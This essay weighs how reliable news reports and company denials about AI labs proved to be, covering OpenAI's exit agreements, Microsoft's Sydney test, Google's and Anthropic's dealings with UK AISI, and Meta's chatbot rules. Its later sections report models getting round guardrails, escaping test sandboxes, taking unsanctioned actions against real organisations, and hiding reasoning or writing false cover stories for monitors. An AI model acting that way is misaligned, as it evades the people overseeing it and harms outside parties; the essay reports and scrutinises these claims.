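It was also hard to check whether OpenAI had written to everyone, because a person still under the agreement could not say so. By 1 June, LessWrong users had compiled an incomplete list of more than 500 former employees who might have signed, only five of whom had publicly reported being released. The users worried most about people now working on AI policy or safety evaluations, since the public might take their silence about OpenAI as approval.

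The organisers' solution was a "non-disparagement canary". They took the idea from internet companies that post a notice saying they have never received a secret government demand for customer data, and remove it if they receive one. The organisers asked former OpenAI staff who were free of the terms to say so in a comment or by email. Each person who did would make the others' silence a little more suspicious.

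In response to the appeal, Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service said they had never signed, and the organisers took them off their list of concerning examples, with a note explaining why. Barnes, a leader of an organisation that evaluates OpenAI's models, disclosed that she had signed a secret promise not to disparage the company and that it had recently released her. She doubted that the promise had affected her much, because she had assumed it didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she had sold her equity to avoid a conflict of interest. She thought ordinary confidentiality agreements did more to restrict criticism. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also considered them as a possible reason why the Right to Warn signatories didn't give more detail.

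Former employees' silence was much harder to interpret. The 2017 employee said nothing at first because of the secrecy clause, and felt free to speak only after asking OpenAI's human resources department for permission. Jacob Hilton, another former employee whom OpenAI had released, thought most people did not want to attach their names to a controversy. Many did not want to criticise their old employer anyway.

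Piper joined the discussion and said she was quite confident that OpenAI had widely retracted the contract. About half a dozen people she had interviewed before the letters went out later told her that OpenAI had released them. They had nothing obvious in common that would have let the company single them out. Many others had since confirmed their release to her. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, except people with mutual agreements, who included Sutskever and probably the OpenAI leaders who had left to found Anthropic. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email, but OpenAI released them if they asked.

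Piper had good evidence of a broad release, much better than the forum's count of public declarations, because people could talk to her without being named. A sceptical user replied that OpenAI might still have left out a few important people. Piper couldn't rule that out, since someone afraid to speak publicly might also have been afraid to contact a reporter. Such omissions seem unlikely, though, because OpenAI would have gained little from them and risked another scandal.

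### Anthropic's clauses

In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a similar allegation about Anthropic. He wrote on LessWrong that the company had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He said he was confident of this from private information he could not share. He was not aware of Anthropic threatening anyone's vested equity, and described the arrangement as a significant financial incentive to sign.

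Readers had almost no way to check the claim. Habryka would not estimate how many people had signed, because he wanted to protect his sources. Several current and former Anthropic employees replied that they were under no such agreement, but this did not contradict his claim. One of them had thought his original wording referred to all employees. Habryka apologised for the ambiguity and added "at least some" to the post.

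Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then confirmed that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in the severance agreements it offered to some departing staff, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had never tied these terms to vested equity. It had decided that using them routinely conflicted with its mission, and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was free to say so.

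McCandlish expressed regret over the wording of some earlier agreements, but critics later cited former employees who said the gag clauses had been explicit, and accused him of lying about how ambiguous the wording was. In a follow-up, he wrote that people could now disclose that they had signed "regardless of whether there was a non-disclosure previously preventing it", which left unsettled what the old contracts had required. Anthropic would also continue to honour mutual agreements.

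McCandlish clearly promised that people who had signed an agreement with Anthropic were free to say so. As for whether they could criticise the company, he invited anyone with concerns about an existing agreement to email Anthropic, whereas OpenAI had announced a general release. But Anthropic's original practice was considerably milder than OpenAI's, because someone who turned down severance lost only money they had not yet earned.

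Anthropic's review began about two weeks after Piper's first report, which suggests that the OpenAI scandal prompted it. Outsiders learned of the review only because Habryka posted. His claim turned out to be right, but he gave no evidence for it, so readers could judge it only by his reputation until McCandlish replied.

### Accuracy and delay

The first Vox report was highly accurate on its main claims, but contracts are unusually easy to report accurately. Hundreds of people may have had copies, nobody had to recall the wording from memory, and OpenAI could not plausibly deny it once Vox had published it. The accounts of Altman's firing, by contrast, depended largely on what people remembered of private conversations.

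Piper got a few details slightly wrong or left them out. She wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it, but the text made only its terms and the settlement amount secret. This matters little in practice, because nobody could mention the ban on criticism without revealing a term. She also did not mention that former employees could still talk to government agencies, which a policymaker would have wanted to know.

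She also wrote that Kokotajlo had to surrender his equity. He believed he was giving it up, but if he left in April, his 60 days had not run out when the story appeared. simeon_c later wrote that OpenAI had given the units back. OpenAI's statement that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity may therefore be literally true, and no former employee has been shown to have lost any. One LessWrong user who had first doubted that OpenAI could touch vested equity changed his mind after the second report and called the company's denial verifiably false. But the documents proved only that OpenAI had threatened to cancel vested equity, not that it had done so.

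The first account was more accurate than complete. It left out the seven-day deadline, the tender offers, the signatures and how long the practice had lasted. The second report filled most of these gaps within five days. Vox marked its additions with dated notes. On LessWrong, the organisers of the canary appeal added a dated note when Hilton challenged another of their claims. They had read a clause against interfering with OpenAI's relationships as a ban on anything that might hurt its business, while he argued that it only covered poaching staff, investors and the like. His reading fits the text better, since the clause lists specific relationships.

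OpenAI also changed its position quickly, from a bare denial to an apology to a general release in less than a week. Its employees were angry, and the remedy was easy to carry out. But it never publicly explained how Altman could have signed the agreement without knowing about the threat.

LessWrong users traced the ban on criticism back to at least 2017, partly from the account of the former employee who worked there that year, so it stayed hidden for at least six years. By Kwon's account, the threat to equity dates from 2019, so its event lag was roughly five years. A few other former employees were free of the terms, because they had not signed or OpenAI had never offered them the agreement, but none of them exposed the practice before Kokotajlo did.

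Nearly all of that delay was also knowledge lag, because OpenAI wrote the terms and its staff sent them out. The knowledge lag shouldn't be counted from when Kwon said the team "did catch this", which would cut it to about a month. That would treat the equity threat as something OpenAI discovered in the spring of 2024, when its representatives were already using it to get people to sign.

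## When companies denied or ignored a report, who proved right?

OpenAI's denial that it had ever cancelled anyone's vested equity may well have been true. Four other company responses look worse in light of later evidence. Microsoft denied a true report, and OpenAI did not respond to one that was probably true. Google left a simple question unanswered for almost five months, and the answer was roughly what its critics had suspected. Meta confirmed that a leaked document was genuine but said its worst parts were a mistake.

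### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

On 23 November 2022 a user in India, Deepa Gupta, complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney, whose replies included "you are irrelevant and doomed". The post was public, but hardly anyone noticed it until February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in the West and users there got similar replies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus then drew attention to the Indian complaints, according to Al-Sibai in *Beta Busted*. Fortune (2023) could not verify Gupta's exchange, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the Indian test at first.

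Outsiders still did not know which model Microsoft had used in India, or whether anyone had approved it. Microsoft's joint safety board with OpenAI was supposed to review powerful models before release. In a submission to the British government's AI summit, dated 26 October 2023 according to the AI policy archive AGORA (*2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*), Microsoft wrote that the two companies had used this process on "several frontier models, including GPT-4". A British official reading it would probably have concluded that the board approved GPT-4 before anyone outside the companies used it.

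On 4 June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, contradicted this in The New York Times. He said some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. This seemed weak evidence, because he was passing on what colleagues believed. Microsoft denied the claim.

Microsoft's denial also made the whole Right to Warn letter look weaker. Kokotajlo and his co-signatories had published the letter the same day, and Platformer wrote that readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed. It described the Bing story as Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times article and added that Microsoft denied it.

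Microsoft later reversed its denial. On 8 August 2024, Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of the US Congress, wrote to Altman that Microsoft had first denied the test "before reversing course". They referred to Microsoft's "admission" that an early version of GPT-4 was in use in India before safety approval. For the reversal they cited the Times article of 4 June, which the newspaper had presumably updated, so Microsoft took at most nine weeks to admit what it had denied. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, dated the confirmation almost two years too late, placing it after The New Yorker's investigation of April 2026. Platformer's newsletter still carried the denial, with no correction, in July 2026.

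It is unclear whether Microsoft's press office lied or hadn't checked. A company that runs many experiments on its search engine could lose track of one. Either way, the denial was bad evidence, and a policymaker would have done better to trust the former employee's hedged, second-hand claim. The public learned of the Indian test about three months after Gupta's complaint, but took about a year and a half to learn that the safety board hadn't approved it.

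How much OpenAI knew is also unclear. According to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker article, OpenAI advised against the test, but its leadership wasn't told about it. Both can be true only if the people who gave the advice didn't tell the leadership. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who later fired Altman, reportedly heard about the test informally after a board meeting, not from Altman.

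### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In mid-2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The promise was unusually concrete for a safety commitment, and it helped OpenAI recruit.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and publicly complained that the team had not had enough resources. Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, noted that Altman thanked Leike for his contributions and did not argue back. Four days after Leike's post, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. His sources, unnamed people familiar with the team's work,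 said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down requests for chips and that the team's share never came close to 20%.

OpenAI's executives did not comment to Fortune, and the company did not immediately respond to Quartz. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team, made the claim under his own name. According to TheZvi's summary of a podcast interview in *OpenAI #8*, he said that OpenAI had broken the commitment and that this was part of a pattern. He was in a good position to know, but he also had a grievance, since OpenAI had fired him that April, reportedly for leaking.

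The first figure came in April 2026, when The New Yorker reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team's share of computing power had been about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That figure may not be directly comparable with the 20% OpenAI promised. The promise was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, while The New Yorker's figure may be a share of everything the company had while the team existed, and OpenAI was growing quickly. News reports mostly shortened the pledge to "20% of its computing power", which hides the possible mismatch.

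The difference matters less than it might seem if the pledge meant that the team would have a fifth of the 2023 machines at its disposal, which is the natural reading. For 2% of the later total to equal 20% of the 2023 total, OpenAI's computing power would have had to grow tenfold while the team existed, which was less than a year. That is very hard to believe. But the pledge can also be read as a total to be used over four years, or about 5% a year if spread evenly. In that case, 2% would be enough if OpenAI's computing power had grown two and a half times, which isn't absurd. OpenAI could also have planned to provide most of the computing power in the later years.

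The percentages alone don't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, but the other evidence is stronger. A company on schedule would have had less reason to keep refusing its safety team's requests, and OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, with about three of the four years left. It could have kept its promise by giving the computing power to other safety researchers, but Altman didn't tell The New Yorker that it had. He said vaguely that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

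The team very likely did not get what OpenAI had led it to expect. Two named members and several unnamed people support this, and OpenAI has had plenty of chances to rebut it. The figure of 1% to 2% is less certain, because Fortune and The New Yorker may have spoken to some of the same people. Only OpenAI's records of who used which chips could confirm or refute the figure.

### Google and the British testers

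Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. At the Seoul summit in 2024, it had promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders help to assess the risks of its models. For *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) therefore asked Google whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had evaluated the model. A spokesperson replied that Google had tested it before release but did not address the question about governments. The lack of an answer was more noticeable because Google had given earlier Gemini models to UK AISI.

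Google said the card was missing because the release was "experimental", but days earlier it had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

The documents that followed didn't answer the question. PauseAI campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, but the dates in its timeline, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, agree with those in the press. The timeline records that the first model card, on 16 April, did not mention outside testing. An update on 28 April mentioned external testers without naming them. In the 9 May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report once the model family was generally available. According to PauseAI, the reports that came out by June still did not name the testers or say whether any government was among them. The gap persisted through several documents, so an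 overlooked email from a reporter can't explain it.

Google answered TIME in August, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused the company of breaking its promises. Google said it had shared the model with UK AISI, but only after the release on 25 March. It also named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. TIME's article does not give dates for their work, so they may or may not have tested the model before its release.

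On the same day, Google told Fortune that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI" as part of their development, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) printed the statement without saying when the testing had happened. Each part of the statement can be defended, since development continues after a preview. But most people would wrongly take it to mean that the British government had checked the model before release. TIME received the same statement and also reported when the testing had happened. Somebody who read only Fortune would have been misinformed about the question Fortune had asked in April.

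The late test probably didn't in itself breach the Seoul commitments, which required companies to assess risks before deployment but to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Google's silence is harder to defend. The commitments allowed secrecy where openness would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information, and it is difficult to see how a yes or no about UK AISI would do either. It is fair to criticise the commitments for focusing on public release, because a company's own staff use a model first and some of the most serious risks may arise at that stage, but this doesn't excuse a company from keeping them.

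Google knew the answer the whole time, but the public did not learn it until 157 days after the release, which was 142 days after Fortune had published the unanswered question.

### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta was the quickest of the four companies to confirm anything. On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which told Meta's staff and contractors what its chatbots were allowed to do. The rules permitted the bots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children, give false medical information, and argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic before Reuters published, according to Dawn's version of the Reuters report, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025).

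This settled what the document contained, but not how the passages got into it. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the examples involving children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that Meta had removed them. The document recorded approval by Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist. Its rules also allowed bots to praise a child's attractiveness but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so someone had evidently thought about where the limit should be. This makes a simple mistake less likely, though one could still get through in a document that long.

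Outsiders could not check the correction either, because Meta declined to release the revised document. Stone conceded that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently and had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about. These admissions are more credible than his explanation of the error because they did not benefit Meta.

A lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general brought out more evidence in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) described internal documents in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved minors' access to chatbot companions after safety staff had warned that the bots were capable of sexual interactions. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls and met resistance from the AI division's leaders. Stone said the state's portrayal was inaccurate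 and relied on selective information, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*.

Stone had a point about selection, because a party to a lawsuit picks the documents that help its case. Even these documents show, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, that Zuckerberg did not want the bots to have "explicit" conversations with minors, although he rejected parental controls. The documents don't establish who wrote the passages about romance or why the reviewers allowed them, but they make it harder to believe that Meta was unaware of the risk to children.

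Reuters' original account has held up very well. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* records an award for the agency's reporting on Meta, but Meta's own confirmation is stronger evidence that the account was accurate. The story became slightly distorted as others repeated it. Senator Markey's office wrote in a letter to Meta that the company had not revised the rules until Reuters made them public, whereas Meta says it removed the passages before then, after Reuters had sent its questions. The difference is small, since Meta still acted only once it knew a story was coming.

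### What each kind of response is worth

A denial is evidence against a report only to the extent that the company denies false reports more often than true ones. Suppose a company denies every false report and half of the true ones. Someone who thought a report was 75% likely to be true should then lower that to 60% after a denial. If the company denies every report, its denials should not change anyone's mind. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but the Microsoft case suggests that a flat denial deserves only a modest adjustment. The false denial seems to have done Microsoft little harm, and some readers never learned that it had been withdrawn.

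A denial deserves more weight if it includes details that others could check. It would have been risky for Microsoft to say "The Indian test used this older model, and here is the board's approval" if that was false. OpenAI's statement about vested equity was checkable in this way, because any former employee who had lost units could have refuted it.

Silence is usually weaker evidence than a denial. Press offices ignore questions about true and false stories alike, sometimes because a lawyer has told them to or because the deadline was short. OpenAI's failure to answer Fortune within a news cycle was weak evidence, and its silence became stronger evidence only as the claim kept circulating for two years. Google's silence was informative sooner, because the question needed only a brief answer, Google had promised to provide the information, and replying "yes, before release" would have ended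 the criticism. A company in that position rarely withholds good news. But the silence didn't show what the bad news was, and anyone who concluded from it that UK AISI never received Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been wrong.

Confirmation against a company's own interest is the strongest of the three, but it covers only what the company confirmed. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, but not Reuters' interpretation of it. Statements that sound like confirmation need particular care. Google's statement about UK AISI misled people more than its earlier silence had, because the silence left the question visibly open.

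All four cases are well known partly because damaging evidence turned up later, so they don't show that companies are nearly always wrong when they dispute a report. When a company rightly denies a false story, the reporter may drop it before publication, and there is no leaked document to prove that something never happened. The equity dispute comes closest to a counterexample, though even there the reporting was right about the threat. A fair estimate of how often companies' denials are true would have to include the stories that newsrooms investigated and abandoned, which they rarely publish.

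## Which widely repeated claims about the labs were wrong or unsupported?

Reporters and forum users got some things wrong too. They accused the labs of breaking a promise that nobody could find in writing, and linked Altman's firing to a frightening breakthrough. They also repeated a huge count of incidents without asking how many tests had been run. Most of these claims had some basis in fact, which probably helped them spread.

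### The promise to let Britain test models first

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced a "landmark agreement" at the first AI safety summit. He said governments and AI companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models" before release. A news report on the speech named eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It said they had agreed to "deepen" the access they already gave the government taskforce that became UK AISI.

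The government's press release was vaguer. It said that governments and companies recognised their "crucial role" in testing the next generation of models before and after deployment, including by collaborating on tests for dangerous capabilities. That wording does not oblige a company to hand over a particular model by a particular date. A lab that let UK AISI test a single new model, a month after its launch, could have said it was collaborating.

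In April 2024 Politico reported that the arrangement was failing. Four people close to the matter said that OpenAI and Meta had not given UK AISI early access to test their upcoming models. Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March without such testing, and its co-founder Jack Clark called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, repeated the story in its newsletter. It wrote that only Google DeepMind had shared a model in advance, and called the affair "a strong signal that AI companies should not be trusted" to keep promises that conflict with their business interests.

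Some readers then questioned whether the promise had been made. One commented under the newsletter that Politico might have invented it, or that people might have exaggerated it as they repeated it. On another forum, a user who had seen many accusations of broken commitments asked for concrete evidence of one, and complained that no news story linked to the agreed text. The user later found what seemed to be the document. It contained no promise by named companies to submit future models to UK AISI, and its wording seemed chosen to avoid one.

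The newsletter's author set out the evidence in a reply and concluded that the companies had probably made some kind of verbal or handshake agreement and violated its spirit. But the author accepted that it would be incorrect to say they had broken specific written commitments. The author also rewrote the newsletter's first paragraph, but kept the sentence about not trusting AI companies. The author disclosed the rewrite in a comment, which was better than a silent edit, but people who read only the newsletter would have missed the comment.

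The main evidence for a handshake agreement is that none of the companies had told reporters that Sunak was wrong. That is fairly weak evidence, because a company still negotiating the terms of testing with the British government had good reason not to contradict the prime minister in public. Forum users disagreed about whether the labs should have spoken up. One thought they had a duty to dispel a myth that people in government plainly believed. Another replied that nobody has to rebut everything others make up about them, and that the labs' only duty was not to be ambiguous on purpose. The narrower duty seems right in general, but the labs seem to have had more reason to correct this claim than an ordinary rumour, because a head of government had announced the agreement at a summit they attended and they shared in the good publicity.

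Politico's account of who had shared models is also in doubt. A forum user wrote that people at UK AISI, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had privately called the article "very wrong" and said DeepMind was not the only lab sharing models early. They could not say more because information about unreleased models was secret. Another user remembered hearing from many policy people, some at UK AISI, that the companies really had made commitments. Both reports are hearsay from unnamed people. They could both be true, since the first is about what the labs did and the second is about what they promised.

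Clark's on-the-record remark supports Politico's claim about Claude 3. The private objections may have been about models that were still secret. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that UK AISI had tested its next model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before release, so Anthropic and UK AISI must have been arranging access around the time of the article.

The claim that the labs broke a written promise is unsupported. They probably let people believe they had promised more than they had, and it is still disputed which of them were sharing models in April 2024. That May, many of them signed a text at the Seoul summit, but it was weaker than Sunak's description because it left outside evaluation to the companies' judgement.

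### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Claude 3 set off a second argument about a promise. Its largest version scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4 on many standard tests, and the Center for AI Safety described it as the most powerful language model the public could use. Some people who worked on AI safety had understood that Anthropic would build strong models to study them, but stay slightly behind its competitors so as not to speed up the race. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, recalled its chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling him that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch.

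Anthropic's published statements were softer. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay from March 2023, the company wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It also said it had held back the first Claude in 2022 and begun to release it once the gap to the best public models was smaller. A reader could fairly infer a policy of restraint, but the essay describes an attitude and a past decision, and contains no promise about future models.

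In April 2023, however, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic planned to build a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI then available. Anyone who had read it had little reason to expect the company to stay behind the strongest models.

Moskovitz had no obvious reason to invent the assurance, so Amodei probably did say something like it. But outsiders don't know the exact words or the date, and "meaningfully" is vague. Anthropic could argue that Claude 3 only slightly outperformed a model that was already a year old. Critics who accused Anthropic of breaking a public commitment claimed more than the evidence supports. The evidence better supports the claim that Anthropic gave different audiences different impressions of its plans.

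### Q* and the firing

On 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board fired Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the directors before the firing to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The report linked the warning to Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a project that some staff thought might be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence. One of Reuters' sources said Q* could so far solve mathematical problems at the level of a schoolchild.

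Reuters disclosed that it had relied on two unnamed people, had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. It also described the letter as one factor in a longer list of the board's grievances. These qualifications largely disappeared as the story spread, and many people believed that the board had fired Altman because OpenAI had built something terrifying.

The Verge contradicted the story almost immediately, citing an unnamed source who said that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing. Reuters wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged both the project and the letter in a message to staff, but an OpenAI spokesperson said the message only alerted staff to media stories and did not comment on their accuracy. A week later Altman referred to an "unfortunate leak", which is good evidence that Q* existed but doesn't show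 why the board fired him.

Later events support the research part of the story. In July 2024 Reuters reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry, and in September OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. News reports generally described o1 as the product of Strawberry. Within a couple of years all the leading labs had models of this kind, so the researchers who were excited by Q*'s school-level mathematics had noticed something important.

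Later evidence gives much less support to the claim about the firing. The directors' reasons, as they later came out, concerned Altman's honesty. Sutskever, who as chief scientist was well placed to know about a research breakthrough, testified that he had been considering Altman's removal long before the reported letter.

Nobody has published the letter, so its existence remains unconfirmed. Researchers may well have written to the board about Q*, and the directors may have read the letter but fired Altman for other reasons. The letter and the firing could have happened in the same month without being closely connected.

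### Tens of thousands of incidents

The Q* claim could be checked against later evidence. A number reported without context is harder to assess, because readers can learn very little from it even when it is accurate. The news site Axios published a widely repeated example on 26 September 2026. In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic". These steps included getting round guardrails, hijacking websites and escaping sandboxes, the closed environments in which labs test models.

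The number came from unnamed sources. Mills did not say how many sources there were, how the incidents divided between the companies or how many times the models had run in total. The total number of runs matters most, and the article contained enough information for a rough calculation. Anthropic's system card for its Opus 5.5 model gave a 1.5% rate of attempts to escape a sandbox in one set of tests, and sources told Mills that Anthropic and other companies carry out at least hundreds of thousands of test runs.

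| Test runs | Incidents at a rate of 1.5% |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,500 |
| 300,000 | 4,500 |
| 700,000 | 10,500 |
| 2,000,000 | 30,000 |

At this rate, about 667,000 runs would produce 10,000 incidents, and that is not many runs for several companies combined. The count also includes behaviours other than escaping a sandbox, so a total in the tens of thousands is roughly what one would expect from a low rate and a lot of testing.

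The 1.5% can't be applied to all testing, though. Anthropic stressed that it came from adversarial experiments, in which the model could not solve its task without escaping. Most test runs are probably less provocative and lead to fewer escapes. The table shows how a small percentage becomes a large number, but it is not an estimate of how many incidents there were.

A raw count of incidents also rises with the amount of testing. A lab that doubled its red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) would find about twice as many incidents even if its models had not changed. A lab that did no testing would find none, so the count would make it look safest.

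Mills conceded much of this later in the article, writing that some of the testing resembled red-teaming, that the total included failed attempts, and that most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. Mills also explained that a small percentage of so many runs could add up to tens of thousands of incidents. Yet Mills presented the "sheer number" as a sign that the problem was orders of magnitude more complex than the public knew, and a count without a denominator can't show that. The headline's phrase "security incidents" was also misleading, since most readers would take it to mean break-ins.

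The next day Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) repeated the figure and linked it to calls for government action. Its headline added that some of the incidents involved government sites. The Axios article listed the attempts on government sites among episodes that OpenAI and others had already disclosed, and nobody had said what share of the larger total such attempts made up.

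The UK AI Security Institute had shown how to report such a number properly. When agents it was testing reached the live internet, the institute said it had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, across several models. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model running with its safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks switched off. Those 10 runs are more worrying than a thousand failed attempts to leave a sandbox. Readers could see what counted as an incident, how often it happened and which model took the action.

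The Axios figure is still not reassuring. If there were 20,000 incidents and one in 500 reached an outside computer, there would have been 40 intrusions, which is a lot. If the share were one in 10,000, there would have been two. Both shares are invented, and the article gave no way to choose between them. It did report that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Because a pause sets a company back, this is better evidence of a serious problem than the count.

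### What the employees fear

Two months later Axios published a claim that was even harder for outsiders to check. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates". They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The sources also said that in internal tests the models had become difficult or impossible to control, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

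Two dozen is a large number of sources for a story like this, and it makes invention or a single disgruntled employee very unlikely. But it doesn't show how common the fear is. The sources included people outside the companies, the article did not specify how many worked at each lab or had used the models, and reporters tend to hear from people who are worried. "Many employees" could mean thirty people or a thousand. Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

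The researcher whom Mills quoted at greatest length predicted that if companies keep making models smarter until they are "actually smarter than us", the models will be able to trick people. That fear is reasonable, but it is not evidence about whether the models OpenAI and Anthropic had in November 2026 were safe.

Neither company denied the story. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. These answers are consistent with the sources' account of a serious internal debate, but they don't confirm that the models were uncontrollable. A company also has little reason to deny that its staff care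 about safety.

Some of the background was already public. Both labs had publicized mathematical results from unreleased models, and an unreleased model was involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's alignment lead had written in September that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". Named statements like this, made against the employer's commercial interest, support the general worry better than anonymous ones do. But outsiders can't learn from them how a particular model behaved in a particular test.

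Marketing is a more plausible motive for the companies than for the sources. A model that is too powerful to release sounds like an impressive product, but several sources complained that executives were out of touch with the risks, and some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

Headlines made the story more dramatic. One on the Axios page called the models "too powerful to ever release", although the article reported that some insiders thought the problem fixable. About five hours later, Raw Story published *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026). The summary attached to TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) was more careful than either headline in one respect, because it attributed to "some" employees the view that the models should never be released. All three items rest on the same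 interviews.

The claims that employees made to Axios are unresolved. The employees are very probably sincere, and they may be right. An outside evaluator with access to the models could test what they said about control and hidden reasoning, but their opinion that no safe release is possible would still be a matter of judgement.

### Mythos 5.1 and UK AISI

Whether UK AISI tested a model before release should be much easier to establish, since the answer is yes or no and at least two organisations know it. The question came up again in September 2026, after Anthropic released two models on the first of the month. TechSpot described them as versions of the same underlying model: Fable 5.1, which anyone could use, and Mythos 5.1, which had fewer restrictions and was only for approved organisations. By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Mythos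 5.1 before the launch. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, described the newspaper's sources as "people familiar with the matter".

At first, Anthropic did not explain itself publicly, and the British government avoided the question about Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a government spokesperson who said, presumably truthfully, that UK AISI continued to work closely with its partners, "including Anthropic", and had done pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

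Anthropic's launch announcement said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", as Stan (2026) later pointed out in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. This was a strong hint that UK AISI had been left out, and a careful reader could have asked about it on 1 September, a week before the newspaper reported it.

The reports also got the history wrong. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times called this the first time a major model had been kept from UK AISI before launch. But Google had admitted a year earlier that it gave UK AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release. ITPro claimed more narrowly that it was a first for Anthropic's models, which conflicts with what Politico reported about Claude 3 in 2024. Journalists were now assuming that the labs had always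 shared models early, although two and a half years earlier journalists had accused them of hardly ever doing so.

Most headlines presented the Mythos 5.1 decision as Anthropic's choice, and British officials at first feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. An American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, the request probably explains the decision, and the first reports blamed Anthropic for something its government wanted. Anthropic declined to comment, so this remains an inference. It is consistent with the American government's decision in June to temporarily cut off foreign users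 from two earlier Anthropic models.

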